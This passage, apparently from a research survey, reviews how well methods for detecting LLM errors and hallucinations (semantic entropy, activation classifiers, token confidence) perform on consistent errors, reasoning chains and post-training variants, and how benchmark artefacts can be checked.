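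*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. As models got larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the repeated ones did not. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, detected the varying errors of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with 0.46. The low second score is nearly guaranteed by the definition, since errors selected for perfect agreement can't show disagreement. Other methods also did worse on the repeated errors, which is more informative. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

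Adding the activations of a second model raised that figure to 0.87. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. A teacher model would probably be worse at checking its own student, because the student may have learned the error from it.

### Errors in reasoning chains

Reasoning makes some of these signals harder to use. In an example from *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), a vision-language model has to read a length from a picture. The correct answer is 2 inches, but the model's chain of reasoning concludes that it is 3. This makes "3" a very probable next token, because it is the obvious way to finish the text. The probability now measures whether the answer follows from the chain, and is a much weaker sign of whether the chain is right. Across several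 models, reasoning generally improved accuracy but made the answer's probability a poorer guide to errors. Agreement between samples remained reliable, since a new sample can follow a different chain of reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in text models. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter student from 67 to 88 per cent but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.78 to 0.70. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer after reasoning that cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct title, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 repeated samples.

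The overall effect is modest. Detection got worse in 440 of Cheng and colleagues' 768 comparisons, or 57 per cent. Some of the decline may occur because reasoning corrects the easy errors and leaves the ones that are harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that methods based on agreement decline less than methods based on internal signals, but their counts support this only weakly. Out of 96 comparisons per method, two agreement methods got worse in 48 and 56, while one based on attention got worse in only 41.

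Most of these experiments change the prompt, but Li, Du and colleagues (2026) changed the training in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one to imitate a stronger model's correct reasoning chains and the other by reinforcement learning. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. Before the chain began, confidence predicted success about as well as chance for the imitation-trained copy (AUROC 0.53) and worse than chance for the other (0.32). Confidence at that point reflects only the choice of the first token, which may have little to do with the difficulty of the problem.

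The imitation-trained copy's confidence still carried information about its errors, but it was more useful during the chain than for choosing among finished solutions. Stopping the least confident chains early raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8 to 26.9 per cent. Averaged over four benchmarks, a majority vote of all this copy's solutions was right on 59.8 per cent of problems, but a vote of only the most confident tenth was right on 54.4 per cent. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the same selection raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent.

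Detection was even worse in the long chains about internet protocols that Lu and colleagues audited. The best method was 79 per cent accurate but needed days of computation, and the alternatives had AUROCs below 0.55. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also finds no method that works in every setting. In one of its settings, the best predictor of a hallucination was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75.

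A detector can score well by picking up a superficial feature of the test. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this by comparing each detector with a baseline that uses only text similarity. If the two AUROCs are within 0.05, it flags the detector's score as a possible artefact of how the benchmark was built.
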